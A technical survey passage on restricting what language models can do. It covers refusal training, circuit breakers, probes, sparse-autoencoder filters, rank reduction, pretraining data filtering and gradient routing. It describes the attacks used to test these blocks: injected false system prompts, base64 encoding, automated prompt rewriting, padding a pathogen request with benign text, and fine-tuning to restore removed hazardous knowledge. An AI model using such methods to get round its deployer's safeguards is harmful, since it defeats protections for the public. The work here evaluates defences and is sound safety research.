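A hospital that runs its assistant on its own servers can leave coding and virology in the weights instead of deleting them, and stop the assistant from answering questions about them. Blocking usually needs only a short round of training, and the hospital can reverse it if the assistant starts refusing too much. One copy of the weights can also serve several groups of users. Patients could use an assistant that answers only medical questions, while the hospital's virologists use the same model without the block. If the hospital had deleted the knowledge, the virologists would need a second model.

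In return, the hospital accepts that the weights still hold every blocked ability. Someone who steals them can discard the block, and someone who has only the chat window can keep trying. Rauba and colleagues calculate how much persistence helps. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of producing the unwanted answer, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

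With $p = 0.001$, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of success, and one who makes 1,000 has about a 63% chance. A test with a few hundred prompts could easily miss a weakness of that size.

### Training on requests to accept and requests to reject

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared common ways of blocking on three models with seven or eight billion weights, from the Mistral, Granite and Llama families. In the version published in 2026, Yunis and colleagues define the goal as a function of the request $q$. If $Q_{\text{in}}$ is the set of in-scope requests and $\bot$ stands for a refusal, then

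$$f_\theta(q) \ne \bot \ \text{ for } q \in Q_{\text{in}}, \qquad f_\theta(q) = \bot \ \text{ for } q \notin Q_{\text{in}}.$$

The model should refuse everything except a small set of permitted requests, and its answers to those requests shouldn't get worse. Ordinary safety training, by contrast, teaches a model to refuse only a small set of requests.

The experiments used ten categories of request, including judging the sentiment of a review, summarising news, working out what a described function returns and solving arithmetic word problems. In a typical run, the researchers trained on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject. They then tested all ten categories, including some that appeared in neither set. They compared six methods:

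- A system prompt, which is an instruction placed ahead of the user's message, tells the model to answer only requests related to, for example, sentiment analysis and to reply "I cannot answer that" to anything else.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers to the accepted requests and on the fixed refusal for the rejected ones.
- With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns to prefer the correct answer to the refusal for an accepted request, and the refusal to the correct answer for a rejected one.
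- A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations on a request and decides whether the model may answer. The model's own weights stay as they were.
- Circuit breakers change the model so that rejected requests produce very different activations from before, which disrupts the reply.
- The last method applies fine-tuning first and circuit breakers afterwards.

Every method kept the system prompt, and all except prompting alone also needed examples of requests to reject. Most of this work therefore mixes passive and active scoping. Refusal is the default in principle, but the model learns it from those examples.

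Circuit breakers come from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, who designed them to interrupt harmful replies. With $q_a$ for a request to accept, $q_r$ for one to reject and $h$ for the activations at chosen layers, the loss that Yunis and colleagues used is

$$L(\theta) = \alpha\left\|h_\theta(q_a) - h_{\theta_0}(q_a)\right\|^2 + \beta\max\left\{0,\ \cos\left(h_\theta(q_r),\, h_{\theta_0}(q_r)\right)\right\}.$$

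The cosine is 1 when the new activations point in the same direction as the old ones and 0 when the two are at right angles. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and a rejected request originally produced (1, 0). If training moves them to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6. If training moves them to (0, 1), the cosine is 0 and the second term is at its minimum. Unlike RMU, which pushes activations toward one fixed random vector, a circuit breaker allows any direction unrelated to the original.

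A model with circuit breakers often repeats the same token over and over when it rejects a request. A deployer who wanted a polite refusal would need an extra check, much like the one Exclusive Unlearning uses.

### What varied negative examples are worth

The variety of the reject examples mattered more than their number. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. Yunis and colleagues kept the reject set at 2,048 examples as they added categories, so each category had fewer examples. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning still got much better at rejecting kinds of request absent from the fine-tuning data. Circuit breakers had the advantage when the reject set covered few categories.

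A test on Mistral-7B-Instruct gives some idea of the size of the effect. In one version, the model had to accept six categories of language task, and the reject set covered two others, program execution and arithmetic. The other version swapped the two groups, so the reject set covered six categories. Both versions then tested the model on two unseen categories, question answering and Alpaca's general instructions.

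| Method | Unseen requests rejected (2 reject categories) | Unseen requests rejected (6 reject categories) | Permitted requests rejected (2 reject categories) | Permitted requests rejected (6 reject categories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 42% | 28% | 10% | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28% | 52% | 1% | 0% |
| DPO | 54% | 78% | 1% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 54% | 64% | 7% | 26% |
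| Circuit breakers | 79% | 96% | 10% | 16% |
| Probe | 91% | 93% | 19% | 4% |

Fine-tuned models rejected at least 95% of requests from the categories in their reject set, so a developer who tested only those categories would have thought the block nearly perfect. But they did badly on unseen categories, and those trained with two reject categories rejected even fewer unseen requests than the system prompt did alone. They had presumably learned to recognise arithmetic and program execution rather than the tasks they were supposed to perform. If a hospital fine-tuned its assistant with only coding questions as negative examples, the assistant might refuse to code but still explain how to pick a lock.

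The two versions differ in their accepted tasks as well as in the variety of their reject sets. A model that must accept six broad language tasks should be more likely to answer a general question than one that accepts only mathematics and programming, and this may explain part of the improvement. However, the system prompt alone, which uses no reject examples, did worse in the second version, so that version was not simply easier.

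The accepted tasks also affect how well circuit breakers work. In experiments with a single accepted task, circuit breakers tended to weaken as the reject set became more varied, but here they did better with six reject categories than with two.

The methods also differ in how well the model does its permitted work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines accuracy with overlap between texts, the fine-tuned model scored 0.46 on the language tasks, against 0.25 with the system prompt alone. Some improvement was likely because it had trained on correct answers to those tasks. Circuit breakers left the score at 0.25 because they are designed to preserve whatever the prompted model already did, including its needless refusals. Probes also block legitimate requests, and a hospital would probably switch off a probe that made its assistant refuse 19% of medical questions.

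Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning or a probe as the default, unless varied reject examples are hard to get. They object to circuit breakers mainly because a small change in the number of training steps can greatly change the results, and because the best layers to target differ between models. A developer would need varied out-of-scope requests to notice such a change in results, so circuit breakers may require varied examples for tuning even though they need the least variety in training.

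### Boundaries inside a subject

The hardest boundary for the hospital is between clinical microbiology and virus engineering. Yunis and colleagues tested a similar boundary on a harmless subject by having the model accept only one kind of summary, such as news summaries, and reject all others. When the reject set included the other kinds of summary, the trained methods generally enforced the boundary. When the reject set left them out, circuit breakers and probes still did fairly well, but fine-tuning and DPO did not.

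A model trained to reject only close neighbours of the accepted task can fail to reject more distant requests. After training to accept one kind of summary and reject the others, models with circuit breakers did very badly at rejecting requests unrelated to summaries, although models trained with DPO did well. In sentiment analysis, circuit breakers also rejected distant requests well. Still, a hospital that trained its block only on dangerous virology should check that it also stops requests for malware.

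### How well the blocks resist attack

Yunis and colleagues also attacked the Mistral model after applying each method. They assumed the attacker could write messages but couldn't edit the system prompt. Some attacks inserted a second, false system prompt, added an example of an out-of-scope request with its answer, or began with a permitted exchange before changing the subject. The most elaborate attack used another language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the Mistral model answered it.

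The system prompt and fine-tuning resisted attacks poorly, and DPO failed often. Circuit breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, gave the best balance between stopping attacks and letting permitted requests through. Probes also did well but refused more permitted requests, and one did worse when the attacker opened with a permitted exchange. No method came close to stopping every attack. The test with automatic rewriting used only ten prompts per category because of its cost, so it gives only a rough estimate.

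Requests encoded in base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, got past every method, but the replies were mostly generic greetings or invalid code. These replies would count as failures of the block if only refusals were treated as successes, even though the attacker learned nothing.

To explain the differences, Yunis and colleagues compared each model's activations before and after training. Fine-tuning and DPO changed them mainly near the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout. They suggest that an attacker can more easily get around a change confined to the end. This may be part of the explanation, but a probe changes no activations and was about as hard to get around as circuit breakers.

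### Probes on an academic exam

In a 2025 post, *Scoping LLMs*, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues report a small replication with two Llama 3.2 models of one and three billion weights. They used MMLU, treating science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as in scope and all other subjects as out of scope. Each question has four options, and the researchers added a fifth, E, for refusal.

System prompts failed again. Delcourt and colleagues tried telling the model to refuse anything outside STEM, and also tried first asking it whether a question belonged to STEM. Each version either had little effect or lowered accuracy on every subject.

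They also tried fine-tuning the model so that one chosen feed-forward block would be active only for in-scope text, which came from a biology dataset. They set a random 10% of the weights to zero, then trained the model with a penalty whenever that block responded to general text. In the smaller model, accuracy fell by more than 5% in each out-of-scope group of subjects and by less than 1% in STEM, so most of the out-of-scope ability remained usable.

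The probes, linear classifiers trained on activations from every fifth layer, worked much better. The researchers kept the most accurate probe for each model. With a probe in place, out-of-scope accuracy was at most 5%, and it was below 1% in the humanities and social sciences. Guessing would give about 25%, so scores this low can only come from refusals.

The probes also refused some STEM questions. STEM accuracy fell by 6.5% for the larger model and 18% for the smaller one, from starting points of 48% and 33%. The wording doesn't settle whether these are percentage points or relative drops, and the difference is large:

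| Model | STEM accuracy before | After, if the drop is in points | After, if the drop is relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three billion weights | 48% | 41.5% | about 45% |
| One billion weights | 33% | 15% | about 27% |

The relative reading seems more likely. A fall from 33% to 15% would mean the probe refused more than half of the STEM questions, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of over 90% that Delcourt and colleagues report for their best classifiers. On either reading, the smaller model lost more, which agrees with Yunis and colleagues' finding that probes do poorly on small models.

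The replication is weak evidence of how well the probes would handle unforeseen requests. They were trained on STEM and non-STEM questions from the same exam used to test them, so their training data included examples of what they had to reject. Exam questions are also easier to sort than real conversations, where a patient might ask about a drug's side effects and request help with an insurance claim in the same message.

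### Sparse-autoencoder filters

A deployer who wants to avoid negative examples needs a description of normal in-scope activity. A sparse autoencoder can supply one. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. With $h$ for the original activations and $z = \text{Enc}(h)$ for the features, it learns to minimise

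$$\left\|h - \text{Dec}(z)\right\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term rewards features that let the decoder, $\text{Dec}$, rebuild the activations, and the second keeps most features at zero. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name, such as financial transactions, whereas individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

Hernandez uses sparse autoencoders as filters for passive scoping. In principle, a filter for the hospital could keep the features that medical text activates and set the rest to zero. The thesis finds that the filters make a model safer than prompting or fine-tuning with small added weight matrices does, but "leave room for improvements".

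As with other passive methods, gaps in the retain set matter. If the medical examples don't activate a feature that a rare but legitimate question needs, the filter will damage the answer. Delcourt and colleagues also think that training autoencoders specially for scoping is probably too expensive, though a deployer could reuse existing ones.

### Detecting scope from the path through the layers

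*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders only to detect out-of-scope text, so answers to permitted requests don't change. The method records which features tend to follow one another as text passes through the model's layers.

1. The model reads a text, and a ready-made autoencoder at each layer converts the activations into about 16,000 features.
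2. The system averages each feature over the whole text, discards features that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest in each layer.
3. Over the in-scope examples, it counts how often feature $i$ in one layer occurs together with feature $j$ in the next.
4. It gives a new text a high score if its features form pairs that were rare in the examples.

If $C(i,j)$ is the count for a pair, $N(i)$ the total for feature $i$ and $D$ the number of features, the estimated probability of the transition is

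$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{C(i,j) + a}{N(i) + aD},$$

where the small constant $a$ prevents a probability of zero. The score is the average of $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers.

Suppose a model has only four features, $a = 1$, and feature 1 led to feature 2 five times and to feature 3 once in the medical examples. The transition from 1 to 2 then has probability $(5+1)/(6+4) = 0.6$ and adds 0.51 to the sum that the system averages. The transition from 1 to 4, which never occurred, has probability 0.1 and adds 2.30.

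The method needs in-scope examples, suitable autoencoders and published figures on how common each feature is. It needs no out-of-scope examples, and it doesn't train the language model. Shaheen and Mendelson compared it with a likelihood-ratio test, which also needs only in-scope data, on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion weights. For this test, a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on in-scope text and measures how much more probable a new text is under the copy than under the original.

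The results below are the share of in-scope texts that each method wrongly rejects when set to catch 95% of the out-of-scope ones. The AG News results are averages over four runs, each with a different subject in scope.

| In scope | Out of scope | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 62% | 0.7% | 34% | 1.7% |
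| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a logic test | 3% | 0.2% | 5% | 0.3% |
| One subject in AG News | The other three subjects | 36% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Commands about music, books and films | Commands about weather and restaurants | 15% | 15% | 32% | 9% |
| 150 kinds of customer request | Requests outside the 150 | 83% | 56% | 48% | 64% |

The likelihood-ratio test does much better than the transition method when the out-of-scope text looks different from the in-scope text. The transition method does better on AG News, where the articles share a similar style and differ only in subject. Fine-tuning on business news may teach the copy the general style of news, so that it assigns higher probability to sports reports too.

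Even so, an error rate of 36% is far too high for practical use. The hospital could reduce false refusals by accepting more out-of-scope requests, but it would need examples of such requests to measure that trade-off. With only medical questions, it could set the threshold so that the system refuses, say, 2% of them, but it would not know how many out-of-scope requests got through.

The worst result came from the 150 kinds of customer request, which range from banking to car repairs. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to features that are too coarse to separate so many narrow intentions. A scope that covers many unrelated tasks may also have no common pattern to learn. Medicine is a more coherent scope, but the distinction between explaining a virus and modifying one is narrow, and coarse features could miss it.

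Some errors in the news test were reasonable. When the method learned business news, the technology articles it accepted most confidently were about topics like Intel's profits. The features have labels, so an operator can see that terms about acquisitions and revenue led the system to classify the text as business news. A probe that outputs only "accept" or "reject" doesn't show why it made its decision.

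Checking pairs of features from neighbouring layers was more reliable than checking only whether each feature had appeared in the examples, so the sequence of layers carries information. Given one in-scope and one out-of-scope text chosen at random, checking pairs would identify the out-of-scope text 92% of the time, compared with 84% for checking single features. Checking sequences of three layers did no better than checking pairs.

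Shaheen and Mendelson didn't test deliberate attacks. The averaging in step 2 looks like a weak point, because an attacker could surround one sentence about pathogens with several paragraphs of ordinary medical text. The ten strongest features might then all be medical.

### Lowering the rank of the computation

A gate in front of a model decides once whether to let a request through, and any request it lets through can use the whole model. Rauba and colleagues instead restrict the model's computation with Nested Least-Privilege Networks, which lower the rank of the weight matrices, the number of independent directions in which a matrix can produce output.

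They replace a weight matrix $W$ with a product $BA$ and add up only the first $g$ of its parts:

$$W(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{g} B_i A_i,$$

where $B_i$ is a column of $B$ and $A_i$ is a row of $A$. Suppose a matrix multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 1. For the input (1, 1), the full version gives (3, 1). With $g = 1$, it gives (3, 0), and no input can produce anything in the second position. The setting $g$ works like a dial that the deployer can turn for every request, and turning it back up restores the full computation.

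Cutting the rank of an ordinary trained model can ruin it, so the new matrices need further training. At each step, the procedure computes the loss at full rank and at one randomly chosen lower rank, then minimises

$$e^{-s_{\text{full}}}L_{\text{full}} + s_{\text{full}} + e^{-s_g}L_g + s_g.$$

The model learns the values $s$ along with the weights. For a fixed loss $L$, the best value is $s = \log L$, which gives each loss a weight of $1/L$. If the loss is 2 at full rank and 4 at a low rank, the weights are 1/2 and 1/4. The low-rank loss therefore has less influence on training, which presumably helps protect the full model.

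In Pythia-1B, a model with one billion weights, lower ranks reduced accuracy at checking whether brackets balance. Accuracy fell first on long and deeply nested sequences, while the model could still solve easy ones at moderate ranks. Rauba and colleagues then had the system start at a low rank and raise it whenever the model was uncertain. This needed a lower average rank than any fixed setting to reach the same accuracy, but it required running the model several times on hard problems.

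This rule would be dangerous for the hospital, because a difficult virology question would also make the model uncertain, and the model would then be given more rank. A low fixed rank is not a good default either, because the model would lose difficult medicine but could still answer easy questions on every subject. Setting the rank limits computation but doesn't determine which requests should get more of it. The hospital would need a scope detector to decide that, with all the errors described above.

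A more selective version lowers the rank only in certain layers. Rauba and colleagues rebuilt the feed-forward parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained them on about a billion tokens of general text. Lowering the rank had little effect in most layers, but in a few it damaged particular subjects. By searching for the right combination of layers, they could suppress chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, and reported no loss in the other subjects they tested. Although the adjustable rank comes from the idea of least privilege, this method is active scoping, because a developer must name the unwanted subject and have questions to test it with.

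At low rank, a classifier that read the activations could no longer recover the suppressed information. The restriction therefore seems to remove the information from the activations, whereas a refusal can leave it there. But the restriction lasts only while the rank is kept low, because the stored matrices still contain everything needed at full rank.

Rauba and colleagues argue that repeated questions can't bring back a suppressed ability unless the system allows more rank. They also warn that adaptive prompts or further fine-tuning might recover it, since an ability can be spread over many layers and no rank corresponds to a particular skill. Their evidence comes from models with at most about a billion weights, and larger models may have more ways to compensate for a restricted layer.

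## Separating unwanted knowledge during pretraining

Most of the methods covered so far start from a model that already has the unwanted ability. A developer who controls pretraining can leave the relevant text out of the training data, or confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that the developer later deletes. A hospital is unlikely to pretrain its own model, but it could use one from a developer who spreads the cost of pretraining over many customers.

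Both options are forms of active scoping, because somebody has to name the unwanted domain and decide which text belongs to it. Pretraining corpora contain hundreds of millions of documents, so software has to do most of the labelling, and it makes mistakes. Much of the research is therefore about how cheap and how inaccurate the labels can be and still work.

### Leaving out whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They used a two-stage filter to remove documents about hazardous biology from the training data of some of the models.

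1. A language model extracts key terms from the papers in WMDP's biosecurity forget set. The filter keeps any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which settles the matter for about 92% of the pretraining documents.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that probably contain hazardous biology. It learned from about 198,000 documents, some with labels from experts and others with labels from a language model.

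The classifier used about 0.83% of the model's training compute. A stronger version of the filter skips the classifier and removes all documents with two or more of the terms, which make up 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weaker version uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, where it lowers the share of removed documents from 9.4% to 5.0%.

Neither version noticeably reduced the models' performance outside biology. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, the filtered models did no better than chance in a format without lettered options. In the usual multiple-choice format, filtering lowered the scores, but circuit breakers lowered them further.

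O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on biosecurity papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as those with circuit breakers. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

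A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and the abstract. A hospital assistant that can search the web could therefore regain some of the knowledge the filter removed.

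Filtering also seems to remove knowledge better than behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suspect that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but need no particular knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

Slow relearning may reflect more than missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rescaling some attention weights in the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model left its outputs unchanged but made it slower to fine-tune than the filtered model. The scale of the weights may therefore account for part of the difference in relearning speed between filtered and unfiltered models.

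An attacker who has the missing data can also undo the filtering by training the model on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models with three billion weights that learn from protein sequences. Fine-tuning the filtered model on a mixture of viral and non-viral measurements closed only part of its gap on viral proteins. Training it on the withheld sequences before fine-tuning left no measurable gap.

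### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text and still lets unwanted text through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested removing medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their document classifier flagged 18% of a corpus of educational web pages, but only half of the tokens in the flagged pages were medical, and about 77% of all the pages contained some medical tokens.

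Labelling billions of tokens by hand is impossible, so Rathi and Radford built a cheap classifier in three steps.

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2, a model with nine billion weights. One language model described each of its roughly 16,000 features in words, and another picked out the medical descriptions. About 600 features remained after they discarded unreliable descriptions.
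2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active. In "insert the catheter", for instance, the whole phrase should count as medical.
3. They used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a simple probe on a small language model that reads text in both directions. The probe agreed with the autoencoder's labels about 89% of the time, and running it cost a small fraction of pretraining.

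The main human contribution was a definition of medicine that included virology but excluded public health. During pretraining, the model either processed the medical tokens without learning to predict them or received a placeholder in their position. The second method, called removal, worked better.

Rathi and Radford report that removal caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine in their largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights. To calculate this, they took the filtered model's loss on medical text and estimated how little compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. If $L_f$ and $L_b$ are the losses of filtered and ordinary models as functions of training compute, then

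$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \quad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f).$$

A slowdown of 7,000 means that an ordinary model would have needed only one seven-thousandth of the compute. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size when the data grow in proportion, so this amount of compute corresponds to an ordinary model with about 22 million weights. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 may depend partly on extrapolating below that size. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30.

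The filtered 1.8-billion-weight models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers were often fluent but nonsensical, such as one that attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

The slowdown doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute to restore the knowledge. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers, the model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as one treated with RMU to match the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the one treated with RMU.

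A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when text about it was removed from its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. But token filtering also made it harder to tell branches of medicine apart, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for neurology and infectious disease.

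### What label errors do to a filter

Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes nearly all the unwanted text along with some useful text. A large enough model can learn the useful subjects from what remains, but it still does worse on them as the filter becomes more aggressive.

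Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, gave every token the label of the text around it, and trained the classifier on those labels. These coarse labels worked surprisingly well, producing filters only slightly worse than finer labels did. In another test, a larger model was trained on poor labels from a tiny one. The larger model outperformed the tiny one at classifying tokens, but not at classifying documents.

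Filtering has to start early. Delaying it until 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective.

Hazardous text that a filter misses trains the model like any other text. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to limit this damage by confining what the model learns from hazardous text to weights that the developer will delete.

### Selective Gradient Masking, step by step

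Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed Selective Gradient Masking, a version of gradient routing, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They point out that the filter from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. A developer using such a classifier must either lose useful text or let dangerous text through.

Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted domain. In the main experiment, this was 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the components through which a token draws on earlier text. Write $\theta_f$ for these removable weights and $\theta_r$ for the rest. Training then depends on the label:

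| Text | Reading | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All weights are active | Only $\theta_f$ changes |
| Labelled as wanted | $\theta_f$ is switched off | Only $\theta_r$ changes |
| Unlabelled | All weights are active | Both change |

For unwanted text, the system computes the gradient for every weight as usual, then sets the gradients for $\theta_r$ to zero before the update. From the wanted examples, the rest of the network learns to work without the removable part, $\theta_f$. After training, the developer sets $\theta_f$ to zero.

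Most of the unwanted knowledge in unlabelled text ends up in the removable part of the model, even though this text can change every weight. Researchers call this effect absorption. One possible reason is that more active neurons receive larger updates to their outgoing weights. If a neuron has activation $a$ and the error signal at its output is $\delta$, the gradient for the outgoing weight is $a\delta$. Suppose labelled Spanish text has already taught a removable neuron to respond to Spanish with an activation of 2, while another neuron responds with 0.1. With an error signal of 0.3, an unlabelled Spanish sentence produces gradients of 0.6 and 0.03. The larger update makes the removable neuron more specialised in Spanish.

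Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted domain. They treated all the test stories as unlabelled and measured the gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories mainly changed the removable weights, and English stories mainly changed the permanent ones. However, Spanish stories updated the permanent weights only slightly less than English stories did. They conclude that the size of the updates can't fully explain the effect and that their direction probably matters too.

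### How well masking copes with missing labels

To measure how much unwanted knowledge gets through, Shilov and colleagues withheld the labels of some Spanish stories. With a fifth of them unlabelled, the model read 144 million tokens of Spanish without any masking. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

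$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007.$$

With filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the largest model, which had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

The second experiment trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using the site's own classifier to identify each article's topic. The unwanted subject was biology. A weak filter removed biology articles, while a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to match each model's performance. High values are good for biology and bad for other subjects.

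| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The negative values arise because the filtered models used the saved compute to train on more text about other subjects. The loss in related subjects (middle column) would matter to a hospital, since masking left the model as good at them as an ordinary model trained with 62% of the compute.

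Shilov and colleagues then trained the models on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until they matched an ordinary model's loss on biology. The RMU model needed 50 steps, the weak filter 325, and the strict filter and the masked model 350 each. Masking therefore resisted retraining about as well as filtering, and its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates bad labels better.

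The 350 steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of the biology in the original training data, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch. Some of the knowledge did return more easily, since the masked model at first relearned faster than a weakly filtered model with the same general ability.

### GRAM: one removable module for each domain

Selective Gradient Masking produces a model with a single removable part. A developer with several groups of users may need more combinations of abilities, such as virology for a biosecurity laboratory and cybersecurity for a software company. Filtering the data requires a separate pretraining run for each combination.

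Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, offer a way to get them all from one run. The work, by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer gets a small group of extra neurons for every unwanted domain. If $E_1$ is the ordinary feed-forward part and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the added modules, the output for an input $h$ is

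$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i E_i(h),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if a module is on and 0 if it is off. The general part, $E_1$, is always on.

On virology text, the model predicts with both its general weights and the virology module. Training always updates the module but keeps the general weights frozen for some of this text. On general text, the model sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the general weights learn to work with or without it.

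According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights freeze whenever the model trains on text from one of these domains. In the experiments with scientific text, though, they froze only about half the time. A developer might choose such a compromise because, in tests on children's stories, freezing the general weights every time isolated unwanted topics best but made the model worse at the topics it was supposed to keep.

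Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.8 means that an ordinary model reached the same loss after 80% of its training. They first tested GRAM on a model with 26 million weights and stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules:

| Method | General topics | Special topics kept | Special topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
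| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Roland and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, one small set of weights for each special topic, on top of a frozen, filtered model. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, makes a model's predictions as uncertain as possible on text it should forget, but retraining almost completely undid this effect. DEMix gives each topic its own module and has no large shared module.

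GRAM closely matched filtering, but even the filtered models had a ratio of 0.78 on topics they had not been trained on. Children's stories are similar enough that a model can predict one about aliens fairly well without having trained on any such stories.

The realistic test used models with 800 million weights and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each domain supplied about 40 million tokens, against 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM again performed nearly as well as filtering, and it used a fifth of the training compute that filtering needed to produce five configurations.

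Four modules that can each be on or off give $2^4 = 16$ configurations. The main tests covered the five configurations with at most one module on. Roland and colleagues also turned on all four together, and virology performance held steady. Low-rank adapters, which otherwise came closest to matching GRAM, interfered with one another when combined.

GRAM had a larger advantage when half the training data had no labels. On the removed domains, models with 400 million weights had a ratio of 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. But the labels were missing at random. A real classifier probably makes systematic mistakes, such as missing hazardous biology in an unusual format, and a module might not absorb text unlike anything it has learned from.

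These results are all based on next-token prediction, so they don't show whether someone could still get useful help with a dangerous task. Roland and colleagues also don't know how well the separation would survive later training on instructions or human preferences. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

Later work applies gradient routing to larger models without repeating pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes adding removable adapters to frozen models with up to 32 billion weights. The adapters can isolate what a model learns in later training, but any dangerous knowledge already in the frozen weights stays there.

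### Do the methods improve with model size?

Several results suggest that pretraining methods work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford's slowdown grew with model size, and Shilov and colleagues found less leakage in models with 64 million weights than in those with 8 million. Roland and colleagues tested seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three special domains. With both filtering and GRAM, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed domains, but did about as well or better on virology.

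These measures are relative, and in a summary post, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. They ran only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Their retraining test used about half a million tokens from each removed domain at every size, which was roughly a fifth of the domain's training text at the smallest size but only 0.2% at the largest. Some of the improvement in resistance may therefore reflect a relatively weaker attack.

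In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much retraining models of different sizes could withstand. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and then, once every 50 pretraining steps, took a gradient ascent step on some of the removed documents. The ascent steps make the model worse at medicine while it learns everything else. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

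| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with repeated suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
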